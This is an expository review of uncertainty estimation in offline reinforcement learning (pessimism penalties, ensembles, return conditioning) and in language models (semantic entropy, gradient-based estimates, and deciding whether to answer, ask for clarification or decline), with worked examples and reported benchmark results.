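The errors also add up over a run, because many methods estimate an action's value as its reward plus the estimated value of the best action in the next state. If a run has ten steps, each with its own ten worthless actions and four trials of each, the whole run appears to be worth 7.7.

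Someone with a correct prior would avoid this, because she would know how much the true values typically differ and would pull each average toward the prior mean by the right amount. The highest corrected estimate would then be right on average. Neural networks don't guarantee this correction, so most offline methods use pessimism, which means lowering the estimated value of actions with little data. In the uneven record, subtracting two standard errors from each average cuts the chance of picking the barely tested action from 44% to about 3%.

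### Subtracting a penalty

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, apply pessimism inside a learned model of the environment:

1. The developer trains an ensemble on the record. Each network predicts the next state and the reward, giving a mean and a variance for both.
2. Starting from a recorded state, the policy takes a few steps in this simulated world.
3. The system lowers each predicted reward r̂ by a penalty for uncertainty about the prediction, r̃ = r̂ − λu, where u depends on the state and the action.
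4. The policy learns from the penalised rewards, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

If u is at least as large as the model's error everywhere, and λ is large enough, a policy's return in the penalised simulation is never higher than its true average return. A policy that does well despite the penalties will therefore do at least as well in reality. Yu and colleagues also prove that the learned policy falls short of any other policy by at most 2λ times the total u that the other policy would accumulate. The policy that produced the record should accumulate little u, so the learned policy should do about as well as it or better.

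The theory can require a very large λ. If rewards are at most 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, λ is 99 in the most general version of the theory, so an error of 0.01 would cancel almost all of the largest possible reward. In practice, the developer tunes λ.

The tests used twelve records of simulated robots from D4RL, a standard collection that scores a random policy 0 and an expert 100. The penalty improved the score on eleven of the twelve and raised the average from 23.5 to 36.7. On the other, which mixed expert and mediocre runs of a hopping robot, the penalty lowered the score from 56.0 to 23.7, while plain imitation of the record scored 111.9. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also reports that MOPO often fails to match an expert whose runs are in the data.

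A pessimistic policy can still go beyond the behavior in the record. MOPO, a pessimistic method, learned from a record of a simulated cheetah running, with a new reward for jumping. It scored about 4,017 points, while the best run in the record would have earned 1,809 under the same reward.

### A penalty on the wrong uncertainty

The theory requires u to bound the model's error. MOPO's practical version sets u to the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts. The networks learn this standard deviation as noise, and the formula doesn't include the disagreement between their means. Yu and colleagues intended u to capture both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and acknowledge that it has no theoretical guarantee. Later descriptions conflict. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) label the penalty "Max Aleatoric" in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement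 Learning*, while the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the penalty in MOPO-style methods as ensemble disagreement.

A policy may choose a different action depending on whether it penalizes epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose action A has an average reward of 1.0 over 400 trials, with a noise standard deviation of 2, so its standard error is 0.1. Action B gave a reward of 1.2 in its only trial and has a noise standard deviation of 0.5, so its standard error is also 0.5. Subtracting the standard error, which measures epistemic uncertainty, gives 0.9 for A and 0.7 for B, so the policy takes A. Subtracting the noise standard deviation, which measures aleatoric uncertainty, gives −1.0 for A and 0.7 for B, so the policy takes B. More trials of A would not change this choice because they would not reduce its noise.

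MOPO probably worked because the simulated robots follow deterministic physics. There is no real noise to learn, so the predicted variance mostly reflects the networks' errors, as it did when a network fitted part of a sine curve as noise. Lu and colleagues compared several penalties with the model's error on records from other policies. For the cheetah, the rank correlation was 0.78 for MOPO's penalty, 0.79 for the largest disagreement between two networks, and 0.82 for a standard deviation that combines noise and disagreement. For the hopping robot, the corresponding figures were 0.71, 0.77 and 0.79.

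All three did worse on the cheetah, with correlations of 0.58, 0.58 and 0.61, when Lu and colleagues tested them on policies that had learned to exploit the model's mistakes. It is most important to penalise these policies. Some later systems penalise disagreement directly. The 2025 paper *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* penalises epistemic uncertainty to train real robots from recorded data.

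### The lowest of several estimates

Pessimism also works without a model of the environment. In 2021 An and colleagues proposed SAC-N, which trains N networks to estimate the value of each action and uses the lowest estimate. This lowers an action's value most where the networks disagree most. Using more networks increases the pessimism. If the estimates are normally distributed, the lowest of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of a hundred is 2.51 below.

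Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that SAC-N needs many networks, that ensembles often mix up aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and that taking the minimum separately for each action ignores how the estimates vary together across networks. Suppose one network values action A at 10 and B at 6, and another values A at 6 and B at 10. A policy that takes each action half the time is worth 8 according to both networks, but SAC-N values it at 6 because it uses the lower estimate for each action.

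Their method, ERSAC, uses a set of plausible value estimates for all the actions together, and scores a policy by the lowest value it gets from any estimate in the set. In one version, the set includes every weighted mixture of the networks' estimates, which gives 8 in the example. Another draws an ellipsoid around 90% of the estimates, so a few extreme networks can't determine the result. A third replaces the ensemble with a single network that takes a random input and returns a different plausible estimate for each draw.

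Chenreddy and Delage varied the size of the record and the attitude to risk of the policy that produced it. In one of their tasks, the attitude to risk matters because an operator who always replaces a machine early leaves little data on old machines, and more years of such records hardly help. A score of 100 means performance equal to that of the best policy or, in CartPole and LunarLander, of a trained reference policy.

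| Task and size of record | SAC-N | Mixtures | Ellipsoid (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine replacement, smallest | 84 | 86 | 90 |
| RiverSwim, smallest | 47 | 58 | 60 |
| RiverSwim, largest | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| CartPole, 1,000 steps | 76 | 74 | 79 |
| LunarLander, 1,000 steps | 69 | 74 | 97 |
| LunarLander, 100,000 steps | 98 | 100 | 104 |

The advantage is usually largest when the record is small, as expected if the sets represent ignorance. But the experiments didn't vary the amount of noise, so they don't show that the sets exclude noise. Chenreddy and Delage's method also inherits a problem from evidential networks: its training loss can be lowest when the distribution of values shrinks to a point. Preventing this requires early stopping, a prior or some other constraint.

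### Penalising both on purpose

Penalising noise can be reasonable. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, gives the example of an aggressive treatment that is best for most patients but harms a few. A patient may reasonably prefer a milder one even if the doctor knows all the odds. Optimising for the worst plausible model guards against ignorance, but it ignores this preference because it evaluates a policy by its average return under each model. Rigter considers that suitable when a policy will run many times and luck averages out.

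Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, use one mechanism against both kinds of uncertainty. Their algorithm, 1R2R, works inside an ensemble of learned models:

1. For each simulated action, it draws several possible next states from the ensemble. They differ because each model predicts noise and because the models disagree.
2. It estimates the value of each of these states.
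3. It continues the run from one of the worst, for example from the lowest tenth.
4. The policy learns from these unlucky runs together with the real record.

If the outcomes are normally distributed and value changes linearly with the next state, averaging the worst tenth lowers an action's value in proportion to

1.755 × √(σ_A² + σ_E²)

where σ_A is the noise and σ_E the disagreement between the models. A noise of 3 with a disagreement of 4 costs 8.8, and so does a noise of 5 with no disagreement. The algorithm never has to separate the two.

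In a one-step illustration, ordinary learning chose an action outside the data, where the model's prediction was too high. The best action within the data was 0.4, but 1R2R's caution about noise led it to choose −0.35, which had a lower average reward and less noise.

Two noisy tasks show what each kind of caution contributes. In one, the agent exchanges currency at a fluctuating rate before a deadline. In the other, it sets the doses of two HIV drugs whose efficacy varies at random. The comparison includes RAMBO, a method from Rigter's thesis that trains a policy against pessimistic models, and a version of 1R2R that uses a single model and so has no disagreement between models to avoid. "Worst" is the average over the worst tenth of runs.

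| Method | Cautious about | Currency: average | Currency: worst | HIV: average | HIV: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model-based learning | Neither | 99.7 | 31.4 | 56.7 | 41.2 |
| RAMBO | Ignorance | 99.6 | 28.7 | 73.3 | 52.5 |
| 1R2R, single model | Noise | 80.1 | 61.3 | 64.3 | 47.3 |
| 1R2R | Both | 78.8 | 64.0 | 73.5 | 53.9 |

In currency exchange, caution about noise doubled the score on the worst runs but lowered the average score by a fifth, while caution about ignorance made almost no difference. In the HIV task, caution about ignorance improved both scores, and adding caution about noise changed little. The HIV results varied a lot between training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. MOPO scored 55.0 on the worst currency runs but zero on both HIV measures.

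On robots pushed by random forces, 1R2R did less well than Rigter and colleagues suggest. They report that it was best on records collected during training and on records from a half-trained policy. When their scores for the worst tenth of runs are averaged, it leads only on records collected during training, with 43 against 36 for RAMBO. On records from a half-trained policy, it scores 31, behind conservative Q-learning (CQL) at 37. CQL lowers the estimated values of actions outside the record. It also leads on records that mix expert and mediocre runs, by 59 to 37.

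Rigter and colleagues tuned every method by running its policies in the real task. A developer who has only a fixed record can't do that, so these scores may be optimistic for every method.

### Arguments against pessimism

A pessimistic policy avoids actions whose odds are unknown, so it may never find a better one. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) trained agents to choose between two actions, using a record in which one action earned a reward half the time and the other had never been tried. With a strong enough penalty for uncertainty, the agent always took the known action. An agent without a penalty learned to try the other action briefly after deployment, then keep whichever earned more. Over 100 choices, this agent lost a little reward if the untried action was worse, and gained much more if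 that action was clearly better.

This gain depends on the policy being free to experiment once it is in use, so the hospital wouldn't benefit if the first trial could kill someone.

Removing pessimism also brings back overestimation. Ni and colleagues found that long simulated runs reduce it, because less then depends on the estimated value of the final state. With a discount factor of 0.99, that value has a weight of 95% after 5 steps and 13% after 200. Their algorithm, NEUBAY, often simulates 64 to 512 steps and stops when the models' predictions differ too much, so it uses the estimate of ignorance to end runs rather than as a penalty. On 33 records, it performed about as well as the leading pessimistic methods and set new best scores on seven. It did best on low-quality records.

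In *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, Özalp (2026) raises a different objection, which concerns agents that can still explore. These agents also overestimate values, and many use the lower of two networks' estimates to counter this. Özalp argues that doing so discourages visits to unfamiliar states, which an exploring agent ought to visit. The proposed algorithm, STAC, penalises noise instead. A single network learns the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the one-step learning target (the reward plus the estimated value of what follows), and the agent uses μ − βσ as the value.

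STAC outscored a version that took the lower of two estimates on eight of nine control tasks. The penalty may not explain the whole difference, because Özalp chose STAC's β and dropout separately for each task, and the other version apparently had no dropout. Scores depended heavily on β. As it rose from 0 to 0.5, the score for a hopping robot rose from 1,132 to 3,364, while the score for landing a spacecraft in strong wind fell from 266 to −78. The spacecraft task has real noise, and scores were highest there without a penalty (β = 0). In another test, a larger β made the agent detour around a danger zone, so correcting the estimates also made it averse to risk.

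The terms make these results seem to conflict more with the case for penalising ignorance than they do. Özalp's "aleatoric" uncertainty includes variation caused by the changing policy and by the network's own errors. This variation exists even in a deterministic simulation and would disappear for someone who knew the true values. Real noise is a poor guide to overestimation. In the example of ten worthless actions, the noise is 1 whether each action has 4 trials or 100, so subtracting 0.77 times the noise corrects the overestimate at 4 trials but makes the chosen action look 0.62 too bad at 100. The argument about exploration also doesn't apply to a fixed record, because the agent can't collect new data.

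### Luck taken for skill

Some offline methods do not estimate values. They train a network to predict the recorded agent's action from the state and the return that followed. The user then specifies a high return, and the network outputs the actions that usually preceded one. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer (Chen et al., 2021).

Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 1, and a gamble gives 5 with probability 0.1 and −1 otherwise. The gamble's average reward is 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.4. Every run in the record that returned 5 was a gamble, so a policy conditioned on a return of 5 always gambles and averages −0.4. It treats the noise in the outcome as an effect of the action. Penalizing epistemic uncertainty wouldn't help, because the policy would still gamble after a million runs, when the odds are no longer in doubt.

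Setting a lower target return doesn't always solve this. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a record with a safe action that always returns 1 and a gamble that returns 1 half the time but averages −2.5. If the record contains both equally often, a third of the runs that returned 1 were gambles. A policy given a target return of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17.

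They prove that such a policy reliably achieves a target only if knowing that a run met the target says nothing about how chance turned out in that run. A return of 5 fails this condition because it reveals that the gamble paid off. Their method, ESPER, replaces returns with a quantity designed to meet it:

1. One network sorts the recorded runs into clusters. Another tries to predict each next state from the history, the action and the cluster label. The first network learns to choose labels that reveal the agent's actions but don't help the second one predict chance events.
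2. A third network estimates the average return in each cluster.
3. The policy learns to predict actions from the state and this average, in place of the return that the run actually earned.

In the example of the safe action and the gamble, the safe runs would form one cluster, with an average return of 1, and the gambles another, with an average of −0.4. The highest return a user can then request is 1, which leads to the safe action.

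Paster and colleagues tested this on a simplified version of the game 2048, where the agent earns 1 point for making a tile of 128, and on Connect Four, where a win earns 1 and a loss −1. The Connect Four opponent had a 20% chance of never playing in the rightmost column, and part of the record came from a policy that always played there, so some of that policy's wins were luck. The scores below are each method's best, averaged over three training runs.

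| Task | Asking for a return | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper's text says the return-conditioned policy reaches at most 0.2 in Connect Four, but the paper gives 0.8 elsewhere. ESPER did better than either figure. In 2048, increasing the data from 5% of the record to all 5 million steps didn't improve the return-conditioned policy. This would be expected if its error doesn't come from a lack of data. ESPER came closer to the requested return as the data grew.

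ESPER needs a fairly good model of the environment, and its two competing networks can be hard to train. When clusters are small, the bias toward the best-looking action also affects its averages. If the record has four trials of the gamble, there is a 5% chance that at least two paid off, making the gamble look better than the safe action. With ten different gambles of this kind, the chance that at least one looks better is 42%.

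### Imitating success after 2022

*Dichotomy of Control* (2022) developed the same idea, conditioning the policy only on what the agent controls. This method outperformed return conditioning in highly random environments. But unlike methods that estimate values, it still couldn't combine the good parts of different runs. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved in 2022 that return conditioning finds the best policy only under strict conditions, including nearly deterministic outcomes and a record that covers expert behaviour.

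Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, asks what the method achieves when it doesn't find the best policy. Suppose each run either succeeds or fails, and the new policy exactly imitates the actions in successful runs. If the old policy took action a with probability π(a), the new probability is

π₊(a) = π(a) × Q(a)/V

where Q(a) is the chance of success after action a and V is the overall chance. Actions that succeed more often than average become more common. Russo proves that the success rate can't fall, even if chance affects the outcomes, though the gain may be tiny. If two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and the old policy takes them equally often, the success rate rises from 50% to 50.005%. The new policy can imitate the actions in lucky runs but can't re-create the luck.

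A policy conditioned on a return of 5 can still do worse on average than the old policy. If the old policy gambled half the time, it returned 5 in 5% of runs and averaged 0.3. Imitating those runs doubles the rate to 10%, as the theorem implies, but lowers the average to −0.4. Russo warns that defining success as a return above a threshold can speed up improvement but may lead away from the true goal. Suppose instead that each run counts as a success with a probability that rises linearly from 0 at a return of −1 to 1 at a return of 5. The safe action then succeeds with probability 1/3 and the gamble with probability 1/10. Imitating the successful runs now produces a policy that plays safe 77% of the time and averages 0.68.

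Developers of language models use the same technique when they train a model further on its own answers that passed a check. Sarangi and Sinha (2026), in *Learning from Failures*, study training that also contrasts successes with failures. For single decisions, they prove that this does at least as well as imitating successes alone if the contrast demands a large enough margin and the imitation term has enough weight. For decisions in several steps, they construct a case where imitation alone is better at every setting. Adding failures wouldn't correct the gambling policy if success still meant a return of 5. The safe action would fail every time and the gamble only nine times in ten, so the contrast would also favour the gamble.

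## Language models: answering, asking or declining

A language model also learns from a fixed record, its training text, and each conversation adds a little more data. Many facts appear only a few times in that text, and users often leave out something the answer depends on. The system still has to answer, ask a question, look something up or decline.

A common way to judge a language model's uncertainty is to ask it the same question several times and see how much the answers vary. The answers can vary for different reasons, which call for different actions.

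| Why the answers vary | Example | Suitable action |
|---|---|---|
| Several answers are right | What is one essential component of the fire triangle? | Give the range |
| The question leaves something out | Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*? | Ask which film, or answer for each |
| The model hasn't learned the fact | Where in England was Judi Dench born? | Look it up or decline |

Heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct answers to the first question. The answer to the second, which comes from *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026), depends on which film is meant. Sterling Holloway voiced the snake in the 1967 *Jungle Book* and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 one.

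### Entropy over meanings

Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues proposed in 2023, measures how much the answers vary in meaning:

1. The system samples several answers to the same question, for example ten.
2. It groups answers that mean the same, so "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" count as one.
3. It calculates the entropy of the groups' shares.

If five answers name Holloway and five name Johansson, the entropy is 0.693 nats. It is the same if a model that hasn't learned where Judi Dench was born says Yorkshire five times and Kent five times. If the model says Kent all ten times, the entropy is zero, but the answer is wrong.

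Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain why the method nevertheless does well on many benchmarks. They define epistemic uncertainty as the KL divergence of the model's forecast from the true distribution of answers. If only one answer is right, this equals −ln of the probability the model gives that answer. A model that spreads its forecast evenly over ten answers gives each a probability of 10%, so its epistemic uncertainty is 2.303 nats whichever answer is right. High entropy therefore guarantees high epistemic uncertainty, and low entropy usually means low epistemic uncertainty as long as the model is seldom confidently wrong.

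Neither link holds when several answers are right. A forecast split evenly between two answers may match the true distribution exactly. Tomov and colleagues prove that for any forecast over K answers, the error is zero under one possible true distribution and at least ln K under another, so no formula that uses only the forecast can distinguish the two cases.

To test this, they needed questions with known answer distributions, which they estimated by counting how often Wikipedia states each fact. For the fire triangle, the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, or about 35%, 36% and 28%. They did this for 468 questions from the MAQA dataset and 2,553 from AmbigQA. TriviaQA supplied questions with one right answer. The scores below give the probability that an estimator correctly identifies which of two questions the model has the larger error on, averaged over six models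 with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Estimator | One right answer (TriviaQA) | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Repeating an answer back | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Small network reading the model's internal state | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Mutual information among three models | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Don't You Know?* that many methods for estimating uncertainty work when missing knowledge is its only source, but become less reliable or misleading when there are other sources. On the most ambiguous questions, many estimators ranked the errors in the wrong order more than half the time.

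The error in this test measures how far a model's probabilities are from Wikipedia's frequencies, so it can be large even when every answer is true. A model that names oxygen 90% of the time, and heat and fuel 5% each, is never wrong about the fire triangle, but its error is 1.08 nats, about as large as if it gave the only right answer to a question a probability of 34%. The results therefore show that the estimators fail to predict this distance, which matters less to a user than whether the answer is true.

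Tomov and colleagues also argue that mutual information is unreliable in principle, because an ensemble's members can disagree completely while their average forecast is exactly right. That can happen by luck, as when someone who has never tossed a fair coin forecasts a 50% chance of heads. But if the posterior is correct, mutual information equals the expected error of the average forecast, so it should predict that error across many questions. The near-chance scores suggest that three language models from different developers are a poor substitute for a posterior.

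### Repeating an answer back

Yadkori and colleagues proposed in 2024 to test whether an earlier answer changes the model's next one. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) adapts the procedure to computer code:

1. The system samples answers to the original question.
2. It adds one of these answers to the prompt and asks again.
3. It groups the answers by meaning and uses the model's own probabilities to estimate how likely each pair of first and second answers is.
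4. It calculates the mutual information between the first answer and the second, and treats this as epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose a model gives each of two answers a 50% probability. If these probabilities stay the same when the prompt includes one of the answers, the mutual information is zero, and the method attributes the variation to the question. If the model instead repeats the answer in the prompt 90% of the time, the mutual information is 0.368 nats, which suggests that the model had little knowledge of its own to outweigh the prompt.

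Johnson and colleagues made a similar comparison, but they trained their network on pairs of real answers. An ordinary language model has not had this training and may repeat or avoid an answer for other reasons. If it always switches to Johansson because the prompt mentions Holloway, and to Holloway because the prompt mentions Johansson, the mutual information is 0.693 nats even though the model can answer for both films. Tomov and colleagues consider the method's assumptions unrealistic, and in their test the method did no better than semantic entropy on ambiguous questions.

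### Estimates from the gradient

Sampling many answers is slow. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, estimate both kinds of uncertainty from a single answer:

1. The model generates an answer, and the system records the probability p of each token, a word or part of a word.
2. It averages p(1 − p) over the tokens. This is the noise estimate.
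3. It works backward through the network once to find how much a small change in each weight would change the average p.
4. It squares these slopes and adds them up. This is the ignorance estimate.

The last step approximates the variance of the prediction over the posterior. Suppose a network has two weights, and the slopes of the prediction with respect to them are 0.3 and 0.4. If the weights are independent under the posterior and each has a variance of 0.01, the variance of the prediction is about (0.09 + 0.16) × 0.01 = 0.0025. Nobody knows the variances of the weights in a large language model, so the method assumes that the weights are independent with equal variances, and leaves out the common factor. In the two-weight example, this gives 0.25.

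The missing factor doesn't affect how one model's answers rank, but it prevents a developer from comparing the ignorance estimate with the noise estimate, or one model with another. The approximation also counts some ignorance as noise, because it uses p(1 − p) as the noise estimate. In the variance split, p(1 − p) is the total uncertainty, which for the barely tested coin was 0.25, of which only 0.20 was noise.

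The researchers tested on four language models whether the estimates could predict which answers were right. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the two estimates together scored 0.63, compared with 0.60 for noise alone, 0.55 for ignorance alone and 0.54 for semantic entropy. On TriviaQA, asking the model whether its answer was true worked best, at 0.69. The two estimates together scored 0.61, and ignorance alone scored 0.52, close to guessing. The method was 46 to 107 times faster than the alternatives, but its results varied so much between models that the researchers advise against relying on it for individual answers.

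Semantic entropy scored only 0.55 on TriviaQA here, against 0.82 in the study by Tomov and colleagues, probably in part because the two scores measure different things. Tomov and colleagues compared the entropy of a forecast with an error calculated from the same forecast, and they proved that the two must be related when a question has one right answer. The score of 0.55 is for predicting whether a particular answer is right, which is harder.

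### Uncertainty during reasoning

Many models now write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) tracked the uncertainty of five small models as they solved school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and logic puzzles (ProntoQA). At each token, they calculated three measures of uncertainty (the gradient estimate, p(1 − p) and entropy) for both the next token and the model's final answer. They summarised each of the six resulting series by its average near the beginning, middle and end, its slope, and how closely it followed a straight line. A simple classifier used these 30 numbers to predict whether the final answer was right.

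The classifier scored between 0.73 and 0.81 on the mathematics problems, depending on the model, and between 0.52 and 0.80 on the puzzles. In the best case, the first 300 tokens were enough to reach 0.80 on mathematics, so a system might be able to abandon a failing attempt early. Uncertainty fell more steeply and less evenly in the attempts that ended in a correct answer.

Each of these problems has one right answer, so the answer contains no noise. The study's "aleatoric uncertainty" is largely uncertainty about how the text will continue, and it predicted mistakes slightly better than the gradient estimate did. The experiment shows that how uncertainty changes is informative, but not that the measures separate noise from ignorance. The classifier also needs examples with known answers from the same model and the same kind of problem.

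### Looking for ambiguity in the question

A system deciding whether to ask the user for clarification has to find out whether the question is ambiguous. One approach generates several clarified versions of the question, answers each one, and measures how much the answers differ between versions. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues point out in *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) that missing knowledge distorts this measure. A model that has learned about only one *Jungle Book* film may name the same actor for both films, which hides the ambiguity. A model may also guess differently on two versions that mean the same thing, which makes the question look ambiguous when it isn't.

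Their method leaves out the answers:

1. The model lists clarified versions of the question.
2. It groups the versions that express the same interpretation.
3. In one variant, it also estimates how likely each interpretation is.
4. The system calculates the entropy over the interpretations.

Across three benchmarks, this method detected ambiguous questions with an average score of 0.633, compared with 0.609 for the best method that used answers, and it generated 4 to 26 times fewer tokens. Both scores are low. The method can also flag ambiguity that doesn't affect the answer. "What is the tallest building in the world?" may refer to the highest roof or the highest occupied floor, but if the same building is tallest by both measures, the system doesn't need to ask the user which one they meant.

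### What a follow-up question changes

If users mean the two *Jungle Book* films equally often, even a perfect model has 0.693 nats of uncertainty about the answer they want. Asking which film they mean removes this uncertainty, even though it looks like noise because no amount of training data would reduce it.

This is the chatbot case from the ICLR Blogposts article. Kirchhof and his co-authors argue that the user's reply changes which input the chatbot has, not what kind of input it accepts, because its possible inputs were always all strings of text. This is their answer to the objection that the reply simply adds a feature, like the colour of a coin. Whether or not the reply counts as a new feature, the example shows a danger in applying rules from exploration to chatbots. An exploring agent benefits from ignoring noise, but a chatbot that ignored everything it couldn't learn from training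 data would never ask what the user meant.

Asking the user a question helps only when the user knows the missing information. Someone who asks where Judi Dench was born can't supply the answer, so the system has to look it up. A developer therefore needs to know which source of information would reduce the uncertainty and whether using it is worth the effort.

*Value of Information* (2026) turns this into a rule. For each possible question, the system calculates

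net value = expected utility after the reply − expected utility of acting now − cost of asking

and asks the question with the highest net value, if that value is above zero. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one 0, and asking costs 0.2. If the user is equally likely to mean either film and the model can answer for both, asking raises the expected utility from 0.5 to 1, for a net value of 0.3. If 90% of users mean the 2016 film, asking raises it only from 0.9 to 1, so the system should answer at once. Naming both actors may be better still, since it takes one short sentence and no reply.

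### How many answers the model can give

Tang and colleagues base the decision on how many valid answers a particular model can reach. Their method prompts the model to list possible answers, write a clarified question for each, and then answer that question several times. It keeps an answer only if the model reliably reproduces it. The system declines if no answers remain, answers if one remains, and asks for clarification if two or more remain.

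The recovered answers matched the reference answers best in seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset. The check removes many invented alternatives, but it does not catch a false answer that the model repeats consistently.

The rule also ignores the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose a model has learned that there are two films but can name the actor only for the 2016 one. It has only one answer, so under the rule it gives that answer. If the user is equally likely to mean either film, and a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and declining 0, answering scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 on average. Asking first scores 0.5, minus any penalty for asking, because the system can decline if the user means the other film. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out interpretations a model can recognise but not answer.

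### What models do by default

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten older models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified more than half of the ambiguous ones, though they also flagged many clear ones. The models nearly always answered when given only the question. Even those that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of ambiguous questions, and supplying relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask less. Su and Cardie suspect that training rewards direct answers.

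Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, found that six models asked for clarification or declined to answer on only 3% of questions by default. They then sampled ten answers from each model and put these in a new prompt, with instructions to answer if the samples agreed, ask if they reflected different interpretations, and decline if they contradicted each other on the facts. After a simulated user replied to a clarifying question, the model could sample again and either answer or decline.

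With the best prompt for each model, accuracy rose by an average of 18.5 percentage points. This figure excludes the questions a model declined, and that exclusion accounts for most of the gain in the Qwen models. However, the models tended to decline questions they would have got wrong. Qwen3-14B would have correctly answered only 12.2% of the questions it declined, compared with 68.5% of those it chose to answer directly.

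The models were much worse at identifying why their answers varied. Depending on the model, 55% to 64% of the questions they chose to clarify were ambiguous, compared with 52% to 55% of those they answered directly. The samples showed when an answer was unreliable, but the models often treated gaps in their own knowledge as ambiguity in the question. For example, when samples named different actors, some models explained the difference by citing film adaptations that don't exist.

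### Asking or acting

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, apply the value of information to agents that carry out tasks. Their method, REVOIR, works as follows:

1. A language model lists what the user might want and weights each possibility by how well it fits the conversation.
2. For each candidate question, the system simulates the user's replies, updates the weights, and estimates how good the best action would then be.
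3. It subtracts the cost of the question and the reply.
4. It asks if the result is better than acting at once.

If the user can correct the agent afterwards, acting also produces information, so the system includes simulated corrections in the value of acting.

In a simulated household, the agent had to cook meals while respecting preferences the user hadn't stated, such as non-dairy milk. With examples of other users in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did about 6 points better than an agent that always asked.

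On ambiguous questions with GPT-5.4-mini, a version of REVOIR that chose questions by how much they reduced uncertainty was about as accurate as REVOIR itself but asked more questions. A reply can reduce uncertainty about the user without changing what the agent should do. When users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications in total than the other methods. Language models played the users in all these tests. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful only in combination with another.

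More reasoning was not a substitute for the calculation. When GPT-5.4-mini decided for itself whether to ask, it requested very few clarifications above low reasoning effort, and its accuracy did not rise consistently with effort. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues think the model used the extra tokens to compose a better answer rather than to work out whether the user meant something else.
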